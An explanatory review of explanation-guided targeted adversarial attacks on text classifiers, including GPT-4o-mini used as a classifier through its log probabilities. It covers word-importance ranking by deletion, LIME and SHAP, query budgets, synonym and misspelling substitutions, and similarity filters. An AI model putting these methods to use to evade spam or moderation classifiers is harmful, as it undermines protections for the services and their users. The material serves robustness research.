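# Explanation-guided targeted adversarial examples against text classifiers under restricted access

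## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and limited access

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes. Examples include spam filters, news sorters and programs that label film reviews as positive or negative. An adversarial example is a text altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although a human reader would still give it the original label. Researchers build such texts mainly to measure how robust a classifier is, but anyone can use the same methods to evade one.

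Explanation-guided attacks find adversarial examples by computing which words influence the classifier's output, as one would to explain a prediction, and then changing those words. A targeted attack also tries to make the classifier assign the text to one particular wrong class. Neither requires access to the model's internals, so classifiers that companies offer over the internet are also exposed to these attacks.

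### What a classifier takes in and returns

AG's News, a collection of English news items, is a common test bed. According to *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), each item has a title and a short description and belongs to one of four topics (World, Sports, Business or Science/Technology), and the items average 43 words. A classifier for this task computes a probability for each topic, and the four probabilities add up to 1. Its prediction for a text X, written F(X), is the topic with the highest probability.

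Two kinds of model can sort news items into the four topics. BERT, a language model from 2018, needs further training on labelled examples. After training on 120,000 news items, it classified about 94% of the test items correctly. A large language model can classify the items without labelled examples. In *Precise Language Deception*, Gniewkowski, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, a prompt that described the four topics and asked for a single digit. It classified 85% correctly, as did the open model OpenChat. Such a model writes text and does not directly output a probability for each topic, but OpenAI's interface can return the log probabilities of the tokens it writes, and the values for the class digits can be converted into class probabilities. An attacker can then get much the same output from both kinds of model.

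One test item reports that court-appointed referees want New York State to spend another $14 billion on city schools. GPT-4o-mini classified it as World, which matches the dataset's label. When Gniewkowski and colleagues replaced "state" with "commonwealth", the model classified it as Business instead. The example is neat but slightly odd, because a school budget in a single American state is hardly typical world news, and some readers would have chosen another topic for the original text.

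### The definition of an adversarial example

Jin and colleagues give a compact definition. Let X be the original text and X′ the altered one. Then X′ is a valid adversarial example if

F(X′) ≠ F(X) and Sim(X′, X) ≥ ε.

The function Sim scores how similar two texts are, from 0 to 1, and ε is the lowest score the attacker accepts. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) also require that the classifier labelled the original text correctly.

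The second condition, that the edit must preserve the text's true label, keeps the task from being trivial. Anyone can turn a positive film review into a negative one by replacing "great" with "awful". The classifier's prediction changes, but the new prediction is correct. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* to show why the condition is needed.

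The definition should therefore require that a human reader would give both texts the same label. Sim replaces that reader because asking a person about hundreds of candidate texts is impractical. It is often the cosine between the two texts' vectors, which come from a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns sentences into lists of numbers. Sim can fail even when it measures meaning perfectly. Morris and colleagues observe that if the task is to tell modern from early modern English, changing "why" to "wherefore" may keep the meaning but change the correct label. More often, the encoder misjudges the similarity. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) defines second-order adversarial examples as texts that fool the similarity model, so that a flaw in Sim is mistaken for a flaw in the classifier.

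An attack's success rate therefore depends heavily on the choice of ε. Morris and colleagues asked people whether the edits made by TextFooler, the attack of Jin and colleagues, preserved meaning. The average answer was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, below the 4 that means "agree". When Morris and colleagues raised the similarity thresholds to match human judgement and added a grammar check, the success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. They sort the conditions an attacker may impose into four groups: meaning, grammar, overlap of characters, and whether a reader would suspect tampering. Which conditions apply depends on the use. For example, a misspelling that would stand out in an academic paper might pass unnoticed in a child's homework.

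### Untargeted and targeted attacks

Let y be the correct class. An untargeted attack succeeds if F(X′) ≠ y. A targeted attack succeeds only if F(X′) = t, where t is a wrong class the attacker chose beforehand. The similarity condition applies to both.

In a hypothetical example, a classifier assigns a news item probabilities of 0.60 for World, 0.25 for Business, 0.10 for Science/Technology and 0.05 for Sports. An edit lowers World to 0.35 and raises Business to 0.45, Science/Technology to 0.12 and Sports to 0.08. The edit succeeds as an untargeted attack and as an attack aimed at Business, but fails as an attack aimed at Sports. Further weakening the words that support World may never make Sports the most probable class.

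With four classes, pushing the correct class's probability below 0.25 guarantees an error. To produce a chosen class, an attack must raise that class's probability above each of the other three, which requires more than 0.25 and is guaranteed only above 0.5. In a two-class task, causing an error and producing the chosen class are the same, because lowering one probability necessarily raises the other, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) note in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*. Results on film reviews, a two-class task, are therefore weak evidence of how well an attack can be steered.

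The goal also changes how the attacker scores texts and words. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) score each candidate text in an untargeted attack as one minus the probability of the correct class, y. A targeted attack must also account for the probability of the target class, t, and it gains most from altering words that support y without supporting t. The differential score therefore subtracts a word's importance for t from its importance for y.

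### What the attacker has to work with

An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients, which show directly how sensitive the output is to each part of the input. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, and black-box if the attacker can do little more than send queries. Gray-box attacks fall between the two, but papers define the term quite differently, as Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019) remark in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*. Xu and colleagues use it for an attacker who needs the target model while training a text generator but not afterwards. Listing what the attacker has is therefore safer than relying on the term.

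For an attacker without the model's weights, the most useful access is score access, where they send a text and receive the class probabilities. Small changes to the text then produce small, measurable changes in those probabilities. With label-only access, the service returns just the predicted class, which most single-word edits don't change. Xu and colleagues consider label-only access more realistic, arguing that attackers mostly see labels rather than probabilities. A language model behind an interface gives score access only if the provider returns log probabilities.

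Queries cost money and take time, and a service may cap them or detect many near-identical texts. NIST says recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, though this figure covers machine learning in general, not just text.

The attacker may also have data similar to the target's training data. Vijayaraghavan and Roy gave 60% of each dataset to the target model for training and a separate 30% to the attacker. The attacker can use such data to train a substitute model and probe it freely, or to work out in advance which words tend to affect predictions.

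Finally, a service could supply an explanation with each answer, for instance by highlighting the words that most influenced it. The attacker would then need no extra queries to compute one. Gniewkowski and colleagues don't assume that the service provides explanations. In their "restricted knowledge" setting, the attacker lacks the model's weights but receives log probabilities, has a small set of similar texts (100 for AG's News), and faces no limit on queries. The setting is less strict than its name suggests, because it doesn't cover attackers who receive only labels.

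### From spam filters to word-level attacks

NIST traces attacks on classifiers to theoretical work in 1988 and attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* found that a sender who could test messages on the filter could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 30 words. Without feedback, this took up to 150 words. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to construct adversarial examples, and the one working on image classifiers coined the term. Papernot and colleagues applied the gradient approach to words in 2016. With full access to a film-review classifier, they raised its error rate to 100% on the 2,000 reviews it had been trained on by changing about 9 words in reviews averaging 71 words. In *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017), Liang, Li and colleagues made a classifier assign texts to classes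 they chose. For example, inserting the word "historic" into a description of the Uganda Securities Exchange changed its class from Company to Building. They found the important phrases with gradients or, without access to the model's internals, by masking parts of the text and observing the output. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which scores words using only the classifier's outputs and then misspells the highest-scoring ones.

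### Ranking the words, then altering them

Many later word-level attacks also rank the words before changing any, but not all do. Some use a genetic algorithm, for example, which picks the words to change at random. To rank the words in TextFooler, the attacker deletes each one in turn, sends the shortened text to the classifier and records how far the probability of the correct class falls. A large fall marks an important word. (LIME and SHAP, two general explanation methods, instead compute their scores from many partly masked copies of the text.) The attacker then goes down the ranking and tries synonyms for each word. The attack ends when a synonym changes the prediction. If no synonym for a word does so, the attacker keeps the one that most lowers the probability of the correct class and moves on to the next word.

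*TextAttack* (2020), a software library for such experiments, divides every attack into a goal function, a set of constraints, a transformation that proposes edits, and a search method that picks among them. Ranking the words is part of the search method and reduces the number of queries. If a text has W words and each has T possible substitutes, Yoo and colleagues count (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts. For a 43-word news item with ten substitutes per word, that is about 6 × 10^44. Greedy search avoids most of them by trying every substitute for every word, keeping the best single change and repeating the process with the remaining words. On the same item, that could still take 9,460 queries. A ranked search uses 43 queries to delete each word in turn and at most 430 to try substitutes. The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length in greedy search, but only in proportion to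 the length in ranked search.

Yoo and colleagues included a version that goes through the words in random order, which requires just as few resources and helps show how much of this depends on the ranking being right. The results below are for untargeted attacks on a BERT model for Yelp reviews, with substitutes from the lexical database HowNet.

| Order of work | Success rate | Average queries |
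|---|---|---|
| Greedy search over all words | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Ranked by deletion | 91.9% | 364 |
| Random order | 72.3% | 279 |

The ranking is useful here. It made little difference with substitutes from WordNet, another lexical database, and a different similarity check. In that set-up, the deletion ranking reached 54.3% and random order reached 53.9% with half the queries. On short film reviews, the gap was small or absent in two of the three set-ups. A ranking probably helps when the text is long and there are many substitutes to try. When few edits pass the constraints, an attacker soon exhausts them in any order, so the deletion queries bring little benefit.

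### Measuring an attack

Studies of these attacks commonly report four measures. The success rate is the share of attacked texts for which the attack reaches its goal. The share of words changed and the similarity between the original and altered texts indicate how heavily the attack edited them. The average number of queries per text indicates how much effort the attack takes.

Jin and colleagues report that TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on AG's News from 94.2% to 12.5%. The attack changed 22% of the words, nine or ten in a typical item, and used 357 queries. Average similarity was 0.57, the lowest for BERT across their five classification tasks. One possible cause is that their published algorithm compares each candidate with the text as altered so far rather than with the original, so small differences can add up.

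A success rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. The fall in BERT's accuracy amounts to 82% of all the texts in the sample, or 87% of those it classified correctly before the attack. Gniewkowski and colleagues report a targeted success rate of about 3% for synonym replacement against GPT-4o-mini. Their percentages match whole numbers of texts out of 1,710, a quarter of their 6,840 test items, so they appear to have divided by all items in the starting class, including those the model had already misclassified.

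Success rates from different studies are seldom comparable, even once their denominators are clear. Gniewkowski and colleagues attacked BERT on AG's News with untargeted synonym replacement and succeeded on 2.27% of the test items, whereas TextFooler had reached more than 80%. But they required a sentence similarity of 95%, measured with a different encoder, and they ranked words by their average importance over 100 other texts instead of scoring the words in each text separately. Either change could explain much of the gap, so it is unclear from these two figures which way of ranking words is better.

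## Scoring the importance of each word from queries alone

With score access, an attacker can measure how much a word matters by sending altered copies of a text and comparing the probabilities the classifier returns. The main methods differ in which copies they use. The deletion score needs only copies with a single word missing. LIME uses a random sample of copies with several words missing. Exact Shapley values require copies with every possible combination of words.

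### The deletion score

Let P(y | X) be the probability that the classifier gives to class y for the text X, where y is the class it currently predicts. Let X∖i be the same text without its i-th word. The deletion score of that word is

I(i) = P(y | X) − P(y | X∖i).

A positive score means the word supports the predicted class. A negative score means removing the word raises that class's probability, so the word supports some other class. The attacker sends the original text once and then one copy per word. The AG's News items that Gniewkowski and colleagues used have 38 words on average, slightly fewer than Jin and colleagues counted, so a typical item takes 39 queries.

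Sometimes the removal of a single word changes the prediction itself. TextFooler gives such a word extra credit. If the predicted class changes from y to k, its score is

I(i) = [P(y | X) − P(y | X∖i)] + [P(k | X∖i) − P(k | X)],

which is the fall in the old class plus the rise in the new one. In a two-class task the two brackets are equal, so the word gets double the score. *BufferSearch* (2023), a later attack that borrows this formula, prints the second bracket with its terms swapped. That would push the most useful words down the ranking, so it is probably a misprint.

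Some attacks replace the word with a mask symbol, a placeholder used in training BERT-type models, instead of removing it. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) does this and compares logits, the raw outputs that the model converts into probabilities. The principle and the number of queries stay the same.

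### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME in 2016 to explain individual predictions of any classifier. The idea is that a complicated model may behave almost linearly on texts close to the one being explained.

To apply it to a text of n words, the attacker makes many copies, each with a random selection of words removed or masked. A list of ones and zeros, z = (z₁, …, zₙ), describes each copy, with a one for every word that remains. The attacker sends the copies to the classifier and records the probability p(z) for each. The next step is to fit a linear model, which Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *LimeAttack*, write as

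g(z) = θ₀ + θ₁z₁ + … + θₙzₙ.

The coefficient θᵢ is the importance of the i-th word. The fit chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z) · [p(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(θ),

where the sum runs over all the copies and Ω(θ) is a penalty on complicated models. The weight π(z) makes copies close to the original count for more. Its usual form is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the cosine distance between z and a list of n ones, and σ sets how fast the weight falls. With σ = 0.25, a copy that lacks one of 38 words has a weight of 0.997, and a copy that lacks half of them has a weight of 0.25.

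Gao, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Example Attack against BERT*, illustrate the method with a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a classifier labels as spam. They list five copies with words missing. The probability of spam is 0.99 in the two that keep "channel" and 0.17 in the three that don't. A linear model with θ₀ = 0.17 and a coefficient of 0.82 for "channel" fits all five perfectly. Other linear models do too, because five observations can't determine seven coefficients, and the choice among them depends only on the penalty.

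Real runs therefore use many more copies, usually 5,000. Fazla and colleagues cut the number to 500 to save queries and found that this did little harm on short texts, though they warn that it may do more harm on longer ones. Because the copies are random, two runs can also rank the same words differently. In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) examine this instability for text classifiers.

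### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players according to what each one contributes. Here the words are the players and the class probability is the payoff. If we add the words to an empty text one at a time in random order, putting each in its original position, each addition changes the probability by some amount. A word's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

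Many orders place the same words ahead of word i, so the formula groups them:

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [p(S ∪ {i}) − p(S)].

The sum runs over every subset S of the other words, |S| is the number of words in S, and p(S) is the probability when the text contains only those words. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the words in S come before word i. The values add up to the difference between the probability for the full text and the probability for the empty text. Deletion scores don't have this property, which Zia and Malik (2026) call local accuracy in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*.

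A text of 38 words has 2³⁸ subsets, or 274,877,906,944. At 100 queries per second, an attacker would need about 87 years to send them all.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, is a family of methods for estimating the values with fewer queries. The most direct method draws some orders at random and averages over them. Each order of 38 words requires querying the 37 texts between the empty one and the full one, so fifty orders take about 1,850 queries.

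KernelSHAP draws a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the results, much as LIME does. The difference lies in the weights. KernelSHAP gives a subset S the weight

(n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)],

where C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is highest for copies that are almost complete or almost empty, and the fit must match the full and the empty text exactly. With these weights, a regression over all subsets would return the exact Shapley values. LIME's weights instead fall steadily as more words go missing, so an almost empty copy hardly counts.

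Another version, Partition SHAP, groups neighbouring words, divides the credit among the groups and then divides it within each group. This takes fewer queries than treating all the words separately. DeepSHAP passes the attributions backwards through the network, so an attacker who lacks the weights cannot use it.

| Method | Queries for a 38-word text |
|---|---|
| Deletion score | 39 |
| LIME with 500 copies | 500 |
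| Shapley values from 50 random orders | about 1,850 |
| LIME with 5,000 copies | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | about 275 billion |

The length of the text can change which method needs fewer queries. Deletion needs one query per word, while the attacker chooses the number of LIME copies. For a 900-word article, 500 LIME copies would take fewer queries than deletion, but they would be too few to determine 900 coefficients, so the result would depend heavily on the penalty.

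### Two words with the same effect

Suppose a film review contains both "dull" and "tedious". The classifier gives "negative" a probability of 0.95 for the full review, 0.90 if only one of the words is missing, and 0.50 if both are.

The deletion score of each word is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. The Shapley value of "dull" is its average effect over the two orders in which the words can be added. If "dull" is added before "tedious", it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.90, a change of 0.40. If it is added afterwards, it raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, a change of 0.05. The Shapley value is therefore 0.225, and "tedious" has the same value. The two Shapley values add up to 0.45, the whole difference between 0.95 and 0.50, while the two deletion scores add up to only 0.10.

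LIME's coefficients depend on how the four versions of the review are weighted. If all four have equal weight, each word's coefficient is also 0.225. If each missing word halves a version's weight, the coefficient is 0.167. If the version missing both words has zero weight, the coefficient is 0.05, the same as the deletion score.

The deletion score correctly predicts that removing one of the words changes little, but only the Shapley value reflects the large effect of the two words together. Which score is more useful depends on how many words the attacker is willing to change. Suppose there is a third word, "slow", whose removal always lowers the probability by 0.10, and assume for simplicity that altering a word has the same effect as removing it. Deletion scores rank "slow" first, and Shapley values rank it last. After one change, the probability is 0.85 with the deletion ranking and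 0.90 with the Shapley ranking. After two changes, it is 0.80 with the deletion ranking and 0.50 with the Shapley ranking.

An attacker could also recompute the deletion scores after each change. Once "dull" is gone, the score of "tedious" rises from 0.05 to 0.40. But each recomputation requires another round of queries, and it helps only after the attacker has altered one of the two words, which the attacker had little reason to do based on the original scores.

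In the opposite case, two words affect the prediction only together. Suppose a review says a joke "fell flat", and the probability of "negative" is 0.90 with both words and 0.50 if either is missing. Each word then has a deletion score of 0.40 and a Shapley value of 0.20. The deletion scores add up to 0.80, twice the real effect, but they are useful to the attacker because they show that one change is enough.

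### Scores from a language model behind an interface

All these methods need a class probability for each copy of the text. For a large language model, this probability comes from the log probabilities of the digits that stand for the classes. In a demonstration by Gniewkowski and colleagues, 0 stands for cat and 1 for dog, and the text mentions a barking dog, a meowing cat and a cow. They alter only the text, not the prompt, so any change in the answer comes from the text.

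Digits are convenient because a single digit is normally one token, the word or piece of a word that a language model writes at each step. A name such as "Science/Technology" spans several tokens, each with its own probability. If the log probability of "0" is −0.22 and that of "1" is −1.71, the probabilities are e^−0.22 = 0.80 and e^−1.71 = 0.18. Gniewkowski and colleagues leave out the remaining 0.02, which belongs to tokens that don't stand for any class. The attacker can rescale the other two probabilities to 0.82 and 0.18 and use them like the output of any other classifier.

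Each query includes the full prompt, so it is more expensive than a query to a small classifier that receives only the text. Gniewkowski and colleagues reuse one average word ranking, so a new text requires no ranking queries. They think scoring the words separately for each text would probably work slightly better.

Word scores are also hard to rank when a model is so confident that its probability stays close to 1 whichever word is missing, because all the scores are then tiny. On Polish Wikipedia articles, which GPT-4o-mini sorted into four classes with 99% accuracy, their untargeted synonym attack changed the prediction for only one of 358 test texts. They attribute this resistance to the model's high confidence.

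Log probabilities help a little here. Suppose that removing a word lowers the probability of the predicted class from 0.9999 to 0.999 in a two-class task. The deletion score is only 0.0009, but the probability of the other class has grown tenfold, so its log probability has risen from −9.2 to −6.9. An attacker who compares log probabilities or logits can therefore rank words that look almost equally unimportant on the probability scale. This makes the ranking clearer but doesn't make the model easier to fool.

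### Unnatural text and a recent repair

Removing words from a sentence can make it ungrammatical. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad", which becomes "movie bad". The classifier learned from complete sentences, so its response to such a fragment may have little to do with how it treats the original. A word's importance score may then reflect the broken grammar as well as the word's absence.

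The problem is probably smaller for the deletion score, because each copy still has 37 of the 38 words. LIME's copies often lack about half the words, and calculating Shapley values also involves texts of just one or two words. The methods that account for combinations of words therefore depend more on how the classifier behaves on unnatural text.

LIME-LLM, which Mihaila and colleagues published in January 2026, picks words to mask and has a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the main experiment) replace them instead of leaving gaps. The rest of the text stays verbatim. Half of the copies are meant to keep the predicted class, and the other half to push the text towards a different one. LIME-LLM then fits a weighted linear regression, as LIME does. An earlier method, LLiMe, has a language model paraphrase the text freely, but vocabulary, syntax and tone then all change at once, so the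 regression can't separate their effects.

Mihaila and colleagues tested explanations of BERT classifiers on 50 texts from each of three datasets, including SST-2 (short film-review sentences) and CoLA (sentences to judge for grammatical acceptability). They measured how well each method's word ranking matched the words human annotators had marked as important. Their main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random scoring would give about 0.5.

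| Method | SST-2 | CoLA |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.255 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.544 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM also did slightly better than Integrated Gradients, which requires access to the model's internals and scored 0.665 and 0.540. However, LIME-LLM's score on SST-2 fell to 0.578 with GPT-4.1 in place of Claude.

LIME scores so far below chance on CoLA that reversing its ranking would give 0.745, better than every method in the table. A software default may be the cause. LIME's standard package explains class 1 unless the user specifies another, and in CoLA class 1 means "acceptable", whereas all 50 test sentences were unacceptable. If the default was left unchanged, LIME's ranking would be reversed on CoLA and close to chance on SST-2, where half the test sentences are negative. The results match this pattern, so the true advantage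 over LIME may be smaller than it appears in the table.

Agreement with human annotators does not show that an explanation has found the words that affect the classifier's prediction. If a classifier relies on an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation should give that word a high score, but this measure would count the score as a mistake. Such words are especially useful to an attacker because changing them leaves the meaning intact. LIME-LLM may make them harder to find, since it is more likely to mask words that already look important, such as strong expressions of sentiment.

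The method nevertheless sends the target fewer queries than deletion would for a 38-word text, because each explanation uses only 20 copies. One call to the helper model produces all of them. Mihaila and colleagues measured only the quality of the explanations, so it is still unknown whether 20 copies are enough to rank words for an attack.

### Deletion, LIME and SHAP compared in attacks

The most direct test of a ranking is to use it in an attack and keep everything else the same. Chai, Liang and colleagues (2023) built the XATA attack around this idea in *Additive Feature Attribution Explainable Methods to Craft Adversarial Attacks for Text Classification*. XATA ranks words with LIME or SHAP. They object that deletion poorly handles words with overlapping effects, such as "dull" and "tedious".

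They tested XATA on two-class classification of IMDB film reviews, Yelp reviews and Amazon reviews, and found that it outperformed deletion-based and gradient-based attacks. It also did better on three tasks in which the model predicts a number, such as a text's readability. The abstract of a 2021 version, reproduced on ScienceGate's *sensitivity estimation* page, lists four kinds of target model, including BERT, and states that better explanation methods such as SHAP made the attack more effective.

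Zhu and colleagues came to a different conclusion. They designed LimeAttack for label-only access, but they also tested whether LIME would help an attacker who receives probabilities. They replaced deletion with LIME in a probability-based attack on film reviews averaging 18 words.

Their results table labels the main figures, which range from 0.6% to 8.2%, as success rates, but they are more likely the accuracy that remained after the attack. On the same reviews, Zhu and colleagues report success rates of 46.5% to 65.8% for TextFooler, which ranks words by deletion, although it could change at most 10% of the words. A similar attack that could change more words would be unlikely to succeed on only 1% of the texts. The table below therefore treats the figures as remaining accuracy. The CNN and the LSTM are older, simpler types of neural network.

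| Target | Accuracy before | After deletion attack | Words changed | After LIME attack | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 78.0% | 1.0% | 11.9% | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| LSTM | 80.7% | 0.6% | 12.3% | 0.6% | 12.8% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 8.2% | 16.3% | 8.1% | 17.4% |

The two rankings did equally well, though LIME required slightly more changes. For BERT, it needed about one extra word change in every five reviews. Zhu and colleagues argue that when probabilities are available, deletion already captures each word's influence well, so LIME adds little.

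Text length is one possible explanation for the disagreement. A long review often repeats its verdict in different words, so removing any one word changes little and the deletion scores are all close to zero. An 18-word review has less room for repetition. Gao and colleagues compared an attack that ranks words by LIME with BERT-Attack, which masks one word at a time, and at first sight their results fit this pattern. Each cell below shows the masking figure first and the LIME figure second.

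| Texts (average length) | Accuracy after attack | Queries | Similarity to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long news articles (885 words) | 15.5% → 6.0% | 1,558 → 2,981 | 0.81 → 0.65 |
| IMDB (215 words) | 11.4% → 4.1% | 454 → 742 | 0.86 → 0.80 |
| Yelp (157 words) | 5.1% → 6.1% | 273 → 352 | 0.77 → 0.86 |
| AG's News (43 words) | 10.6% → 16.2% | 213 → 387 | 0.63 → 0.81 |

LIME lowered accuracy further on the two sets of longer texts and less on the two sets of shorter ones. But the last column shows that on all four sets, the more successful attack produced texts less similar to the originals. The attacks may therefore have struck a different balance between success and similarity, in which case we can learn little about the rankings from the table. The comparison may also be uneven, because Gao and colleagues probably ran only their own attacks and took the older attacks' results from earlier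 papers. Their figures for TextFooler on AG's News are identical to those that Jin and colleagues published in 2019.

Fazla and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by changing only the ranking method within their own attack, which tries several partly altered versions of a text in parallel. They attacked two-class classifiers of news and social media posts, and used a score that combined success, preserved meaning and preserved spelling. LIME scored higher in three of seven comparisons and one-word masking in the other four. For one classifier and dataset, the better method changed when they changed the search settings. LIME always used more queries, 1.7 to 7.5 times as many as one-word masking.

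On short texts averaging 47 words, the attack used 557 queries with LIME and 112 with masking, and reached almost the same score. The gap of 445 is close to the difference between LIME's 500 copies and the 47 masked ones, so the search after ranking took about as many queries with either method. On discussion threads averaging 146 words, the attack with LIME used 16,343 queries and succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 5,947 queries and 90% with masking. LIME's ranking was probably worse here. This contradicts the idea that LIME always helps on longer texts, although 500 copies may have been too few for texts of this length.

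The attack's other settings may matter as much as the length. In Zhu and colleagues' test, both rankings brought the CNN and the LSTM down to an accuracy of 1% or less, so a better ranking could hardly have increased the success rate, only reduced the number of words changed. At the other extreme, when the permitted substitutes are strictly limited, no ranking can help much. Yoo and colleagues found that random order did about as well as deletion under such limits. LIME or SHAP is most likely to help between these extremes, when the text has many overlapping cues and the attacker has enough queries to estimate the scores properly. The long reviews in Chai and colleagues' experiments probably have such cues.

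The case for deletion is strong when the text is short and the attacker receives probabilities. For a 38-word news item, LIME with 500 copies needs about 460 more queries than deletion. With 380 of those queries, the attacker could try ten substitutes for every word and measure each one's effect directly.

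## Replacing the chosen words while keeping the meaning

An importance ranking shows which words to alter, but not what to replace them with. Attacks differ in where they get the replacements and how strictly they check them. Most of the attacks below date from 2018 to 2021, and researchers tested them mainly on BERT-type models.

### Where replacements come from

PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency), a 2019 attack, replaces words with synonyms from the dictionary WordNet. WordNet lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word, but PWWS pools the synonyms from every sense. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, give the example of a review that reads "I highly recommend it". WordNet's only synonym for "recommend" in this sense is "commend". Pooling adds "urge" and "advocate" from another sense, to push for something, and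 these don't fit the review.

Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 word swaps that PWWS made in AG's News items. Only 20% matched the sense of the original word, and 75% belonged to a different sense. These shares are approximate because a program identified each word's sense, and such programs make mistakes.

A synonym for the wrong sense of a word can reverse a text's true label. Chiramal and Soh (2025), in *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI*, ran PWWS on film reviews, and it changed praise for a director's "tremendous skill" to "terrible skill". Both words can mean "extreme", as in "a terrible hurry", which is probably why PWWS found the swap in WordNet. Chiramal and Soh list the result as a successful attack, but most readers would also take "terrible skill" as criticism, so the classifier's new prediction was arguably correct.

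A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. Antonyms such as "good" and "bad" often occur in similar contexts, so an attacker who swaps a word for a near neighbour may reverse the meaning. TextFooler therefore uses a counter-fitted embedding, which pulls synonyms together and pushes antonyms apart, and tries the 50 nearest neighbours of each chosen word.

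Chiang and Lee looked at the 30 nearest neighbours of each word that TextFooler had changed. On average, 1.2 of the 30 were WordNet synonyms, and only 0.2 had the right sense. This test is strict, since an acceptable replacement need not be a WordNet synonym, but some replacements are plainly wrong. Morris and colleagues quote a review in which TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". In an example from Zhu and colleagues, two other attacks that use the same embedding replaced "basketball" with "wildcats", perhaps because many American teams have that name.

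**Language models.** BERT-Attack and BAE, both from 2020, use BERT to propose words for a given position. BERT was trained to fill gaps in sentences, so its proposals usually suit the context, but they may not mean the same as the original word. In "The film was …", "good" and "bad" fit equally well. When Chiang and Lee hid a word and took BERT's top 30 proposals, these included on average 0.08 synonyms with the right sense and 0.06 antonyms. Antonyms are rare, but the attacker keeps whichever candidate lowers the correct class's probability most, and an antonym is likely to do that.

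**Misspellings.** Deleting a character from a word can change how the classifier's input is split. A BERT classifier has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 words and word pieces, and a program called a tokenizer divides each text into entries from that vocabulary. "Brilliant" is a single entry, but "briliant" isn't in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter pieces, for example "bri", "lian" and "t". The classifier must then infer the meaning from fragments that also occur in unrelated words. Older models whose vocabularies contain only whole words treat the misspelling as an unknown word.

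Readers usually correct a misspelling easily, so the text's correct label stays the same. Sometimes, though, deleting a letter produces another real word, as when "friend" becomes "fiend". Misspellings are also easy to spot, and a spelling checker can often reverse them. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) leaves misspellings out of its study for these reasons.

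### Why a synonym can change the prediction

A classifier learns what each word suggests from its training texts, where two synonyms may appear with very different frequencies and in very different contexts. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, compared the original words with their replacements in AG's News. The table gives the words' median number of occurrences in the training data and the share of words that are relatively more frequent in the correct class than in any other.

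| Attack | Occurrences, original → replacement | Most frequent in correct class, original → replacement |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 736 → 18 | 67% → 25% |
| PWWS | 889 → 24 | 60% → 16% |
| BERT-Attack | 585 → 344 | 66% → 23% |
| BAE | 617 → 4 | 53% → 9% |

Most replacements are words that the classifier rarely saw in training. BERT-Attack's replacements are fairly common words, but like the others they tend to be typical of the wrong topics. With four topics, about 25% of words would be most frequent in the correct class by chance. The share is lower for replacements from PWWS and BAE, so they often add evidence for another class as well as removing evidence for the correct one.

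### Similarity filters

Most attacks exclude replacements whose cosine similarity is too low. For two vectors u and v, this is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A word-level filter applies this to the vectors of the old and new word, and a sentence-level filter applies it to the vectors that an encoder computes for the two texts. TextFooler requires at least 0.5 for words and 0.878 for sentences. BAE sets a higher sentence threshold, 0.936, but has no word-level filter. BERT-Attack requires only 0.2 for sentences, and PWWS uses neither filter.

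A high sentence similarity can't guarantee the same label. Suppose an encoder adds up word vectors that all have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. If an attacker replaces one word of a 20-word review with an unrelated word, the similarity is 19/20, or 0.95, whichever word it was. Real encoders are much better than this, but one word can still determine a sentence's label while making up only a small part of it, as "tremendous" does in the review above. The importance ranking increases this risk because it leads the attacker to those words.

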